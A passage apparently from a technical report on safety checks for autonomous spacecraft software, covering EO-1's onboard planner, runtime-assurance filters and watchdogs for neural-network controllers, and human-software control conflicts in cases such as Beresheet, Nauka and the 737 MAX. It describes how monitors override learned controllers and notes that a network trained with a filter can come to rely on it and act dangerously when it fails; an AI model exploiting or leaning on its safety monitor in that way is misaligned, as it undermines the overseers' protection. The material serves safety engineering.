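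Adding a fourth layer of the same kind barely helps, because it shrinks only the second term. Cutting the share of failures that come from common causes from 5% to 1% lowers the total to about 1 in 10,000. These rates are invented, and the engineers on Earth Observing-1 did not publish real ones. But the satellite had several possible common causes.

The engineers generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, so that the two would agree. Cichy and colleagues print an example for calibrating Hyperion. According to a comment in the model, the instrument's cover must be open, but the rule below it and the SCL check generated from that rule both require the cover to be closed. The comment may be wrong, or the mistake may be only in the paper. But if the rule were wrong, SCL would not catch the error, because its check is a copy of the rule.

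Still, it can be reasonable for the planner and the checks to share a model, because two sets of rules written by hand may contradict each other, and engineers have to review both. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues concede in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that a single model for planning and execution would have been easier to validate than the two they used. A sensible compromise would be to generate the routine checks from the planner's model and have different people write the checks for hazards that could destroy the spacecraft, using the hardware documents instead.

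Shared sensors are another common cause. The onboard protections against sun exposure in the table depend on whether the instrument covers are open. If they all use one sensor and it reports an open cover as closed, SCL may allow the turn and fault protection may not react. After the anomalies, the engineers suggested checking more than one reading. Hyperion's cover, for example, has one reading for whether it is open or closed and another for how far it has opened.

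The agent's layers also shared a computer. In January 2005, a new program for summarising science data mistakenly wrote its results into CASPER's memory, and CASPER later crashed during an apparently idle period. Neither program had issued a bad command, so checking commands could not have prevented the crash. However, according to *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005), the agent ran on a second processor, separate from the main spacecraft processor. A fault response restarted the second processor, and the satellite returned to conventional control.

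A test can miss a mistake in the software if the test contains the same mistake. In the July 15 anomaly, the rule and the simulator both treated the transceiver's readings as valid before the transceiver was on, so more runs on the same simulator would not have exposed the error. Tran and colleagues say that modelling errors were the most common type of anomaly, and that many escaped testing because the simulators were based on incorrect assumptions about the satellite.

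### The cost of refusing a command

Every check will sometimes refuse a good command, and each added layer increases the number of these errors. Suppose that each of three layers wrongly refuses 1 activity in 10,000. With 7,800 activities a week, the satellite would lose about two a week, and more if later activities depend on the ones refused. A fourth layer would raise the number by a third, yet it would stop few additional dangerous commands if the layers mostly miss them for the same reasons.

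Even small timing differences can cause a false refusal. If CASPER expects an instrument to start drawing power at 10:00 and the instrument starts slightly early, CASPER counts both the measured and the predicted power. It may then delete other activities, such as an observation, to fix a shortage that doesn't exist, even though the figures agree again by 10:00.

A false reaction by fault protection can be harder to explain. In November 2003, the satellite's data recorder switched off near the end of an observation the agent was controlling. The processor had been 80% busy at that point in tests on the ground, but in flight it reached 100%. This delayed a background task that checks memory for errors, and after eight seconds a fault response cut the recorder's power. The task wasn't urgent, because it only had to go through the memory a certain number of times a day.

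The team took two and a half weeks to find the cause. The response was not in the documentation they had, and they found it only by reading the code. They then changed the flight software to record an error instead of switching off the recorder.

Limited telemetry slows such investigations. *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004) reports that CASPER could send only 248 bytes at a time, about once a minute. These messages included the change it made to a plan but not the alternatives it had rejected. Engineers could replay its decisions on the ground if they could reproduce the starting conditions, and they could request more detailed logs from the satellite.

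A false refusal on Earth Observing-1 usually meant missing a picture or a contact, but one nearly ended the mission of NEAR, a NASA spacecraft on its way to the asteroid Eros. NEAR was flying a stored command sequence under conventional fault protection. On December 20, 1998, it started its main engine for a 15-minute burn that would help bring it into orbit around Eros, but the burn stopped within a fraction of a second.

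*The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert et al., 1999) traces the aborted engine burn to a safety threshold. The software was supposed to stop the engine if sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 m/s², but the normal jolt of the engine starting probably exceeded 0.15 m/s². The engine had also produced a jolt on its only earlier burn, in July 1997, but nobody had recognised its significance.

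The commands that then ran to handle the aborted burn were missing a necessary one, and the spacecraft began to turn out of control. It lost contact with Earth for 27 hours, fired its thrusters thousands of times and used up 29 kilograms of fuel. Fault protection kept the battery from draining completely, but the investigators thought it might also have prolonged the recovery. They never fully explained what happened.

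NEAR survived because it had enough fuel for another attempt. A second burn on January 3, 1999, put it on course to reach Eros 13 months late, with little or no fuel to spare. A spacecraft with only one chance to enter orbit would have lost its main objective, even though the engine had worked normally.

The investigators suggested ignoring the accelerometers during the brief engine start-up, or at least filtering their readings more heavily or raising the threshold then. The check would still protect the rest of the burn. Raising every threshold would be a poor solution, because an engine that really does push sideways can also cause the loss of the spacecraft.

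Engineers can also make the first response to a failed check less drastic. SCL could usually delay a command until the satellite was ready and, if a critical command failed, try it again. If that didn't work, CASPER could change the plan. These options work much better for an observation, which can often wait for another orbit, than for an engine burn that has to happen at a particular time.

How strict a check should be therefore depends partly on how much harm a refusal would do. On July 15, 2004, SCL could refuse to erase the images with little harm while the recorder still had free space. Refusing to switch on the transceiver would have meant losing the satellite's transmission if the operators hadn't been there to start it by hand. The transceiver rule needed a test on real hardware before it was allowed to block a contact.

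## Safety filters that override a learned controller

The checks on Earth Observing-1 could refuse a command, and the satellite usually lost a picture at worst. Refusal works poorly for a learned controller, which steers the vehicle continuously. If a satellite is drifting towards another one and a check blocks its next thruster command, the satellite keeps drifting, so another program has to supply a safe command. Engineers call this runtime assurance, which means monitoring a controller while it runs and replacing or correcting its output before the vehicle breaks a safety limit.

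### Why a neural network is hard to verify

A trained network is usually fixed, so the same readings always produce the same command, but there are too many possible readings to test them all. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that turned a small German satellite in orbit. The network's original version took 39 numbers as input, and trying every combination of only ten values for each would take 10^39 tests. Nor can a reviewer work out what the network would do in the untested cases by reading it.

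Each command from a learned controller changes how the vehicle moves, which changes the next sensor readings, so a small error can grow until the vehicle is in a situation unlike any in training. Neural networks tend to perform well on cases that fall between their training examples and badly on cases outside that range. Training also takes place in a simulator, which leaves out some of what the real hardware does.

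Mathematical proofs can cover whole ranges of inputs at once, but so far only for small problems. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports one such proof, made with researchers at Stanford, for a network that docks one satellite with another in two dimensions. The proof showed that from any starting point within a bounded region, the satellite would eventually dock and never hit its target above a safe speed. The paper describes this result as state of the art, but the network had few inputs and outputs and the motion was simple. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) still describes such methods as impractical for complex spacecraft control.

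With runtime assurance, engineers can leave the network unproven. They verify a smaller program that can overrule it.

### How control passes to a backup

At each control step, a basic system works as follows:

1. A monitor reads the state of the vehicle and the command that the network has just produced.
2. A decision rule predicts whether the vehicle would stay safe if it carried out that command.
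3. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, a backup controller, which is simpler and already verified, takes over.
4. When the vehicle is safe again, control returns to the network.

This arrangement is called Simplex. Engineers proposed it in the 1990s as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system was running. In symbols, the switch is:

u_act = u_des, if the path predicted under u_des stays in the safe set

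u_act = u_b, otherwise

Here u_des is the network's command, u_b is the backup's command and u_act is the command that reaches the hardware.

The safe set should contain only states from which the backup can still prevent harm. A satellite one metre from its target hasn't hit anything yet, for example, but it may be moving too fast to stop. Engineers can describe the set with a formula before the flight, or the monitor can simulate the backup's path at each step and check whether it stays within the limits.

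Some backup controllers only bring the vehicle out of danger, for example by braking or entering safe mode. Others can continue the mission with simpler, more predictable control, though perhaps less efficiently.

### A docking example

Suppose a satellite is 50 metres from another and approaching it in a straight line. It can brake at 0.01 m/s². If the monitor detects a problem, switching to the backup takes 10 seconds, during which the satellite keeps moving at constant speed. What is the highest safe closing speed?

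The satellite covers 10v metres during the delay and v² / (2 × 0.01) metres while braking, so the limit is:

10v + 50v² = 50

The answer is about 0.90 m/s. Without the delay, it would be 1 m/s.

If the range sensor reads 50 metres but the true range is 45, the filter still permits 0.90 m/s. After the delay, the satellite has 36 metres left and needs about 41 to stop, so it hits the target at about 0.3 m/s. The filter has worked as designed and its proof is still correct, but the proof holds only for the state that the sensors report.

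A wrong model of the vehicle has the same effect. If the range is correct but the thrusters have lost a fifth of their strength, the satellite makes contact at about 0.4 m/s.

The usual remedy is to plan for the worst error that engineers consider possible. If the range reading may be 5 metres too high, the filter should treat a reading of 50 metres as 45 and allow only 0.85 m/s. This reduces the allowed speed by only about 6%, but the protection depends on the engineers having chosen the right bound.

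The choice may become harder as networks are also used for sensing. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a small satellite that tracked the Moon using a learned model of thermal images to control where it pointed. If a filter took its readings from a model like that, the filter's proof would depend on another network that is hard to verify.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A control barrier function lets the filter act earlier and more gently than a Simplex switch, which does nothing until the vehicle reaches the limit and then takes over completely.

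The engineers first write a function h that measures the safety margin and is zero at the limit. For the docking satellite, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

h = r − v² / (2a)

where r is the range, v is the closing speed and a is the strongest available braking. The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when the margin h is zero and grows with h. If α(h) is 0.05h, with time in seconds, the margin may shrink by at most 5% of its current value per second. A satellite with 10 metres to spare may lose half a metre in a second, and one with 1 metre to spare may lose 5 centimetres. Because the permitted loss shrinks with the margin, the margin never reaches zero.

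For this satellite, the condition works out as a minimum amount of braking, a × (1 − 0.05h/v). At a range of 50 metres, and leaving out the switching delay, it gives the following limits:

| Closing speed | Margin h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 m/s | 18 m | No braking, and acceleration of at most 0.00125 m/s² |
| 0.90 m/s | 9.5 m | Braking of at least 0.0047 m/s² |
| 1.00 m/s | 0 m | Full braking, 0.01 m/s² |

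If the network's command breaks the condition, the filter looks for the closest permitted command. It minimises the squared difference between u_des and u_act while keeping the condition true for every safety limit. At 0.90 m/s, if the network commands no thrust, the filter brakes at 0.0047 m/s². If the network already brakes at 0.006 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If the network also fires a harmless sideways thruster, the filter can keep that part of the command, whereas a Simplex switch would discard it.

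The method needs more mathematics than a switch does. Designers have to write a suitable h for each limit, and they need a vehicle model accurate enough to predict how h will change. The filter also has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step, which is a concern because spacecraft processors are slow.

In the STARS paper, Hobbs and colleagues report that the networks and most of the filters they tested took well under 2 milliseconds to run on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors. A controller that runs ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each step. The calculation was faster when the network's command was already safe. Radiation-hardened processors, which survive best in space, are usually much slower than either type.

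### The STARS programme

Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) was a three-year programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) to develop networks that could fly several satellites around another one to inspect it, along with filters to keep them safe. AFRL's fact sheet *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)* calls AI "brittle" and warns that a mistake on a satellite could cost billions of dollars. On a military satellite, a mistake could also lead to the deaths of soldiers who depend on its images and communications.

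The human operator is on the loop. Before a manoeuvre, the operator chooses among networks trained for different priorities, such as saving fuel or finishing quickly. The operator also sets the filter's limits and ranks them by importance. If the result is still unacceptable, the operator can send scripted commands that override the network.

Besides avoiding collisions, the satellite must slow down as it approaches its target, keep its sensors away from the sun, charge its battery, keep its parts at a safe temperature and stay able to communicate. It must also avoid any path on which losing its thrusters would lead to a collision. Barrier functions handle most of these limits together. The cap on total fuel did not fit the method, so the engineers used a switch for it.

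Training a network with the filter running can guide it towards safe behaviour. One finding, however, is that unless the training penalises each intervention, the network comes to depend on the filter in risky situations and doesn't learn the safe behaviour itself. Such a network could perform excellently in tests with the filter on and then be dangerous if the filter failed. It would also weaken the usual argument for having two layers, since the network would make more dangerous errors in the situations where the filter normally catches them. Penalising interventions is an easy fix, and engineers can check whether it worked by testing the network with the filter off.

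The programme tested its software on the ground. In one laboratory, drones moved as satellites would in orbit, and the controller stayed on task and within its limits despite real disturbances. In another, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person with a joystick replaced the network, and the filter kept the platform from pointing a sensor into a forbidden zone. This test was useful because a person can deliberately steer towards the limit, whereas a well-trained network may rarely go near it. It also showed that a filter need not depend on how the controller works.

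### LeLaR on InnoCube

LeLaR, from the University of Würzburg in Germany, was the first learned attitude controller to work in orbit, according to its developers. An earlier European project had planned to let a network adjust a conventional controller on the OPS-SAT satellite, but it tested full control by the network only in simulation and on the ground. LeLaR flew on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched on January 14, 2025. LeLaR's network reads the satellite's motion once a second and sets the torque of three reaction wheels.

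The engineers trained the network entirely in simulation. They rewarded it for turning the satellite quickly towards the target and keeping it within about 1 degree, and penalized it for spinning the satellite or moving it away from the target. To prepare the network for differences between the simulator and the real satellite, they varied how hard the simulated satellite was to turn by up to 15% on each axis. They also measured the sensors' noise in a vacuum chamber and made the simulated noise 20% larger.

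After the original network was on board, but before the first test, the engineers tightened the safety limits so that the satellite could turn no faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis. Spinning faster might bend its antennas or interrupt communication. The original network had trained without this limit, but it completed a turn on October 30, 2025, settling within 1 degree after 114 seconds. The team then trained it further, with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, so that it would normally stay well below the 20-degree limit.

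A program called the Safety Cage limits the torque and speed of the wheels, and a separate monitor checks the satellite's telemetry against rules set by operators. If the satellite breaks a rule, the Safety Cage switches the controller off and leaves the satellite idle, with nothing steering it. This simple backup suits InnoCube because the satellite has solar panels on all four long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. A satellite that had to keep one panel facing the sun would need a backup that could steer.

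In December 2025, the engineers compared the network with InnoCube's conventional controller. They counted a turn as successful if the satellite settled within 1 degree of the target on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

| Test | LeLaR | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, six of them identical | 7 successes, in 44 to 96 seconds | 3 successes, in 66 to 74 seconds |
| Six different turns | 6 successes, in 52 to 124 seconds | 2 successes, in 78 and 134 seconds |

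Once the satellite had settled under LeLaR, its average error on each axis was at most about 0.2 degrees. But the comparison with the conventional controller was uneven. InnoCube's most demanding original task needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees, so nobody had tuned the conventional controller to reach 1 degree, the figure LeLaR's rewards were built around. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show how well either type of controller could perform at its best.

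The accuracy is also relative, because InnoCube has no star tracker, a camera that finds a spacecraft's orientation from the stars. The software estimated orientation by adding up gyroscope readings from a starting orientation that the engineers had assigned. An uncorrected gyroscope error of 0.1 degrees per second would make the satellite drift 6 degrees in a minute without the error appearing in the results. An error of that size is plausible on one axis, judging by the noise the team used in training.

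The flight gives stronger evidence that the network could cope with surprises. The wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, and they could stop responding at low speeds. The simulator had included neither problem. Some turns took longer as a result, but the network recovered each time the wheels began responding again.

The Safety Cage never had to intervene, which is a good result for the network but means the Safety Cage has not been tested in orbit against a failing controller.

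### The Air Force CubeSat

On July 28, 2026, AFRL (2026) announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units, within a single orbit and without human intervention. The satellite also carried two kinds of safety software. A watchdog estimates whether the network is entering a situation where it may perform badly. Guardrails check the vehicle's state and the network's commands against fixed safety limits. Both ran in shadow mode, so the flight did not test whether control would switch away from the network in time, how the satellite would behave during the switch, or whether control would return smoothly.

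The announcement contains no performance figures, but the 2026 paper by Hobbs and colleagues gives some, probably for the same flight. The controller it describes grew out of STARS and ran on a CubeSat with a watchdog. The network had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the sun. The network chose where the satellite should point, and conventional software moved the wheels.

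As the sun approached the target direction, the network turned the sensor away. The satellite stayed outside the 45-degree limit but stopped meeting the pointing requirement about 1,250 seconds into the test. The engineers ran ground simulations from the flight's starting conditions, which closely matched the flight.

The watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model fitted to simulated flights. It uses activity inside the network to predict how likely the controller is to meet its requirements. On the flight data, the predicted likelihood began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite missed the pointing requirement. That would leave plenty of time to switch to a backup. However, this was one event in one flight, and the watchdog rated the situation as similar to its simulations. The result therefore does not show how well the watchdog would recognise an unfamiliar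 situation, when an operator would need it most.

Results for the guardrails were still to come when the paper appeared in October 2026.

### Unnecessary interventions

A filter can override a network that is working correctly. On December 15, 2025, the measured speed of one of InnoCube's wheels jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute, although the satellite's motion showed no change. Two of the wheels had a speed limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute. If such a jump occurred while one of them was actually turning at 1,350, the reading would exceed the limit, and a monitor that acted on a single reading would switch off the controller unnecessarily.

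Waiting for several bad readings in a row would prevent many of these errors, but it takes time. In the docking example, another 3 seconds of delay at 50 metres would lower the highest safe speed from 0.90 to 0.88 m/s, which seems well worth it. For a fault that can destroy hardware within a second, engineers would do better to add another sensor.

Filters can also intervene too early because of where they sit in the command path. The network on the CubeSat sent pointing directions, and a guardrail at that level can't directly limit the torque or turning speed, so it has to choose a more cautious direction or switch controllers. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) write that such guardrails tend to intervene when they don't strictly need to. Filters that can adjust the commands to the wheels or thrusters change much less. However, the team building the filter may not have access to those commands,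 because different suppliers may have designed each layer.

Designers can also make unnecessary interventions less disruptive. A barrier function that makes the satellite brake slightly too soon delays its arrival a little, whereas a switch that ends the manoeuvre may force the operators to wait for the next contact to start again.

### Repeated switching

After the backup returns control, the network may trigger it again. Suppose a docking satellite reaches its speed limit of 0.90 m/s, the backup brakes to 0.89, and the network takes over. If the network still commands a higher speed, the satellite accelerates back to the limit and the backup has to brake again. This cycle could repeat many times, wasting fuel and perhaps wearing out the satellite's valves.

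A simple remedy is to use a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it away. The backup might keep control until the speed is 20% below the current limit. That limit falls as the satellite gets closer, to 0.80 m/s at 40 metres, so a fixed threshold of 0.80 m/s would soon be useless. Engineers can also make the backup keep control for a minimum time, or stop the automatic returns after two or three attempts.

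InnoCube goes further by requiring an operator to reset the system after any intervention. This rules out repeated switching, but the satellite must be able to wait safely until somebody responds. Waiting near another satellite could be dangerous. One possible solution, from STARS, is to use closed elliptical paths around the other satellite, which a spacecraft can follow without using fuel. A backup could steer the spacecraft onto one of these paths and keep it there until the next contact.

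A barrier function avoids an abrupt switch, but the network may keep commanding the satellite toward the limit while the filter keeps correcting those commands. The satellite is then safe but may make no progress. Penalizing interventions during training helps here too. The network also needs to receive the command that the hardware actually carried out, as LeLaR's original network did. Otherwise, it may match the satellite's response to the wrong command when it regains control.

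### When no safe action is left

A filter can only choose among actions that the vehicle can perform. If the docking satellite is 50 metres away and closing at 1.2 m/s, it needs 84 metres to stop, including the distance it travels during the 10-second delay. Even without the delay, the barrier condition would require almost twice the available braking, so the optimisation has no solution. A satellite could end up in this state because a thruster failed, somebody switched the filter on too late, or a corrected range reading showed that the target was closer than it had seemed.

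The best defence is to keep the vehicle away from states from which the backup cannot recover, so the safe set should exclude them. STARS researchers also developed barrier functions that allow for disturbances up to a stated size. The guarantee holds only up to that size, so they may still fail if a thruster breaks.

Engineers should also decide in advance what the filter does when its safety guarantee no longer holds. In this case, full braking after the delay would reduce the impact speed from 1.2 to about 0.8 m/s. If the satellite has equally strong sideways thrusters and the backup is designed to use them, it could instead move about 5 metres to the side before reaching the target, which might be enough to miss it.

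Sometimes a spacecraft can meet each of two limits separately but not both at once. The CubeSat had to point within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the sun. If the sun comes within 15 degrees of the target direction, no orientation meets both requirements. The filter then needs to treat one as a hard limit, which it must never break, and the other as a soft limit, which it may break only when it has no alternative. The sun limit should usually be the hard one, because damage to the sensor may be permanent, while the spacecraft can often repeat a missed observation.

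The same conflict complicates the watchdog's warning at 900 seconds. If the sun was about to make it impossible to meet both requirements, switching to a backup controller would not have helped, because the backup would also have had to turn away from the target.

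## When people and software both act on the same vehicle

With runtime assurance, a single rule determines whether the network or its backup is in control, so the two don't normally steer at the same time. People are harder to fit into this scheme because an operator can switch on a radio or restart a sensor during any contact, and the onboard software may react to the change without any record of why the operator made it.

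Operators infer the vehicle's state from telemetry and the commands they have sent. The software keeps its own record of which equipment is on and what should happen next. When one side acts, the other's information is out of date until it is updated, and decisions based on it may be wrong. This is a shared-state conflict. It can occur even when both sides have the current state right, because neither may have information about what the other will do next.

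Mode confusion, a closely related problem, means acting on a mistaken belief about which mode a system is in. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. For example, pressing a car's accelerator moves it forward in one gear and backward in another, so a driver who is wrong about the gear will move the car the wrong way even though the pedal works. The term usually refers to people, but software can make the same kind of error if its stored mode doesn't match the vehicle's actual situation.

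An agent makes both problems more likely because it changes its plans. Operators can look up what a stored sequence will do at noon, but an agent may have replaced the activity planned for noon since the last telemetry arrived.

### A contact that the planner deleted

On January 31, 2005, the agent on Earth Observing-1 failed to start a scheduled contact with the ground. Tran and colleagues traced the failure to an unscheduled contact several hours earlier, which the operators had arranged without going through CASPER, the onboard planner. The operators had to command the satellite without first receiving its signal, and they switched on its transceiver manually.

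| Event | Transceiver | Next scheduled contact |
|---|---|---|
| Before the unscheduled contact | Off | In the plan, beginning with a command to switch the transceiver on |
| Operators switch the transceiver on | On | In conflict with the transceiver's new state |
| CASPER repairs its plan | On | Deleted |
| Operators finish and switch the transceiver off | Off | Still deleted |

The conflict came from a rule in CASPER's model that allowed the transceiver to change only from off to on or from on to off. The next contact would have broken this rule by switching on a transceiver that was already on.

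CASPER had correctly recorded that the transceiver was on, but it had no information that the operators intended to switch it off at the end of the contact. Because nothing in the plan would switch it off, CASPER projected that it would stay on until the next contact. The operators did not know that their extra contact would make them lose the next one.

Switching the transceiver off removed the conflict for all later contacts. But CASPER did not restore the contact it had deleted, because inserting an activity so close to its scheduled time was risky.

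The engineers fixed the problem by removing the rule. They called this "not ideal" but judged that it posed no risk to the satellite. The change let operators make unplanned contacts without disturbing the schedule. It was a sensible change for a radio command, because switching on a radio that is already on should have no effect.

However, the rule could also reveal that somebody else was using the transceiver. Without it, if an unscheduled contact continued into a scheduled one, CASPER would detect no conflict, and the command that ends the scheduled contact could switch off the transceiver while the operators were still using it.

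Tran and colleagues also suggest having the planner put off resolving a conflict until it has to. If the next contact was four hours away and CASPER needed half an hour to change the plan, it could have waited three and a half hours. The operators would have switched the transceiver off long before then, which would have removed the conflict. But if a conflict was real, the planner would have only half an hour to resolve it and fewer activities it could still move. The engineers had started work on this method, but it was experimental and never flew on the satellite.

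Cutting off the agent's commands during the manual contact would not have helped, because CASPER deleted the contact from its own plan, which required no command. The operators could also have cut off the telemetry CASPER received, but that would have hidden any real fault during the contact as well as the transceiver's change of state.

### Beresheet's sensor restart

The other cases here involve conventional software rather than agents, but people and software conflicted in much the same way. Beresheet was a small Israeli lander run by the nonprofit SpaceIL with Israel Aerospace Industries. It crashed on the Moon on April 11, 2019, after controllers tried to restart one of its sensors during the descent.

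SpaceIL never published its full investigation, but its chief executive at the time, Ido Anteby, described the main finding six days after the crash. According to The Times of Israel's *5-6 attempts to restart Israeli moon lander's engine failed, investigation finds* (2019), he said the command caused the computer to restart rather than switching off the engine directly. The Davidson Institute, an Israeli science education organisation, later published a much fuller account, for which it interviewed Anteby and Opher Doron, who had run the company's space division.

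Beresheet had two inertial measurement units, which measure acceleration and rotation, and could fly well with one. When one unit shut down, the controllers had to decide quickly whether to continue with the other or try to restart the first. They chose the restart, and the following happened:

1. The restart briefly blocked communication with the working unit.
2. For less than a second, the computer received no acceleration data. As programmed, it treated this as a navigation failure and rebooted.
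3. The reboot shut down the main engine. It also erased software corrections that engineers had sent during the flight, because the lander held them only in working memory.
4. The computer rebooted about five times before the corrections loaded again.
5. The engine needed voltage from two sources to start, and after the reboot only one was working.

The last data showed the lander 149 metres above the surface and still moving sideways at about 947 metres per second. Early reports differ on whether the engine restarted. The Times of Israel wrote that it did, but too late, while the Davidson Institute wrote that it stayed off. In both accounts, the command led to a reboot, which led to the loss of the engine.

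The computer had no record that a command had caused the gap in its data or that the gap would last less than a second. The controllers who ordered the restart apparently did not expect it to interrupt the working unit. Someone else may have expected this, because a control room video captures voices objecting shortly after the command. The team had also cancelled several landing drills because of its workload, but nobody knows whether those drills would have included this case.

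Doron attributes the crash to a series of malfunctions, not human error. The crash would not have happened without them, since the command would have been harmless if the two units had been properly separate. But Beresheet's deputy mission director says in the Davidson Institute's *A series of technical problems in the Israeli spacecraft* that the second unit was working. The lander could have continued with it, and the restart could have saved the landing only if that unit had also failed in the remaining minutes.

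A lock on the sensors would address this by preventing the flight software from restarting one unit while the engine was running and the other unit was the only source of data. But the lander would then have to finish the descent without a spare. This was a real concern on Beresheet, because neither unit had been developed specifically for spaceflight and one had just failed.

The software could instead allow the restart but notify the navigation program, which would keep using the last reading until new ones arrived. If the lander's acceleration changed by 1 m/s² during a one-second gap, its estimated speed would be wrong by at most 1 m/s, a small error for a lander that still has to slow by hundreds of metres per second. However, if the working unit did fail in that second, the computer would respond a second later than it otherwise would.

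Neither measure would stop a reboot for some other reason from erasing the corrections. Storing them in permanent memory would prevent that, but a faulty correction there might have disabled Beresheet's only computer.

### Nauka's thrusters

Nauka, a Russian laboratory module of about 20 tonnes, docked with the International Space Station on July 29, 2021. About three hours later, while controllers in Moscow were reconfiguring the module for its new role, its thrusters began firing as they would to move it away from the station. The force overpowered the heavy gyroscopes that normally hold the station steady.

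Officials at the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, gave several explanations for the cause. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021) quotes a statement made the next day by Vladimir Solovyov, flight director of the station's Russian segment, who blamed a brief software failure that triggered a command to withdraw. *Russia blames software glitch after space station briefly thrown out of control* (Osborn and Marrow, 2021) reports that Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Roscosmos, suggested people had relaxed in their "euphoria" after the docking.

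Sergei Krikalev, the agency's director of crewed programmes, gave the most useful explanation. In TASS's *Orbital outpost undamaged in incident with Nauka module docking*, he says a safety algorithm fired the thrusters because the module's control system was still controlling it as a spacecraft in free flight. This fits with the mistaken command Solovyov described and with TASS's *Nauka module docking incident caused by guidance algorithms*, in which Roscosmos says the module was being switched to its docked mode at the time. None of these statements explains why the switch went wrong.

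Controllers in Houston and Moscow knew that Nauka had docked, but they had no immediate way to correct the module's software, which lacked that information. Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director on duty, told The New York Times, in an interview reprinted by the NZ Herald, that only Russian ground stations could command Nauka directly. The module would not be within range of one for another 70 minutes, and controllers had not yet set up a command link through the space station.

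Scoville wondered whether the alarm was false until he saw the thrusters firing on video. The controllers then fired thrusters on another Russian module, Zvezda, to counter Nauka's, and later added those of a docked cargo ship. The opposing thrusters used up propellant and strained the structure between them. The station rotated about 540 degrees, at up to 0.56 degrees per second, and twice lost contact with the ground for several minutes.

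Nauka's thrusters stopped after about 15 minutes. SpaceNews reported that day that Russian controllers had switched them off, but Scoville said he did not know why they stopped, and other reports said the propellant had run out. Scoville was running the control room in Houston, so his account is more credible on whether anyone could send a command. However, TASS mentioned remaining fuel nine days later, so the tanks may not have been completely empty.

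The best protection would be a lock that disables the thrusters at docking and releases them only after controllers have confirmed the new mode. According to SpaceNews, Russian controllers did disable Nauka's thrusters afterwards. Such a lock creates two risks. If the docking latches fail, the module can't back away under its own power. And if a faulty sensor signals a docking while the module is still flying freely, the module can't steer. Requiring two independent signs of docking would reduce the second risk, but if either sensor failed to detect a real docking, the thrusters would stay enabled.

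Controllers could also set up the command link through the station before changing the module's mode. This takes some time after docking, but it would have let them send a stop command without waiting for the pass over Russia.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots are on board, so they don't have to wait for contact with the aircraft, but they can still lose control to software if they don't know what it is doing. Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, a similar malfunction caused another MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

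Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

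On flight 610 that sensor was faulty. According to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the sensor was the only source of data for an automatic system whose existence had not been disclosed. The Los Angeles Times (2019), citing the report, adds that the pilots had never been told how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned.

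MCAS also had too much authority for a system that relied on one sensor. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives notes that a false high reading could make it command the nose down repeatedly. Limiting each movement gives little protection if the software can repeat it for as long as the false reading lasts. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* reports that the flight recorder showed the pilots struggling for control while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

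The software and the pilots each lacked information that the other could have supplied. The software had a wrong value for the aircraft's angle, and the pilots' persistent resistance was a sign that something was wrong. The pilots could feel the aircraft pitching down but did not know that a separate system was causing it. They might also have had to interpret several alerts. The archive lists a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed, altitude or angle-of-attack readings disagreed, none of which identified the system that was moving the stabiliser.

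The people responsible for the aircraft had also failed to share information with each other. The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after mechanics installed the faulty sensor. The defect entry after that flight was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault. KNKT listed nine contributing factors, so it would be wrong to blame the crash on MCAS alone.

The obvious remedy is to add a second sensor and have MCAS switch itself off if the two disagree. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a flight. With one sensor, that is also the chance of a false nose-down command. With two independent sensors, both would have to fail, which would happen on 1 flight in 10 billion. But MCAS would switch off on about 1 flight in 50,000, because either failure would disable it. On those flights, the aircraft would handle differently from earlier 737s, and pilots would need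 training for that.

MCAS could also disengage if the pilots repeatedly acted against it. This rule would clearly give the pilots final authority, but a confused pilot who kept raising the nose towards a stall could then disable the system meant to lower it.

Telling the crews about MCAS would have cost much less than the accidents, although airlines would have had to pay for training. But it might not have prevented both crashes. Investigators had described the problem in their preliminary report before the second crash, in Ethiopia, and the pilots still could not save their aircraft.

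### Recording who holds control

The planner on Earth Observing-1 needed only a little more information about the transceiver. For each shared piece of equipment, a common record could list its state, who may command it, when their control ends and what state they will leave it in. If the operators had recorded that they were using the transceiver until 14:20 and would then switch it off, CASPER could have kept a contact scheduled for 18:00.

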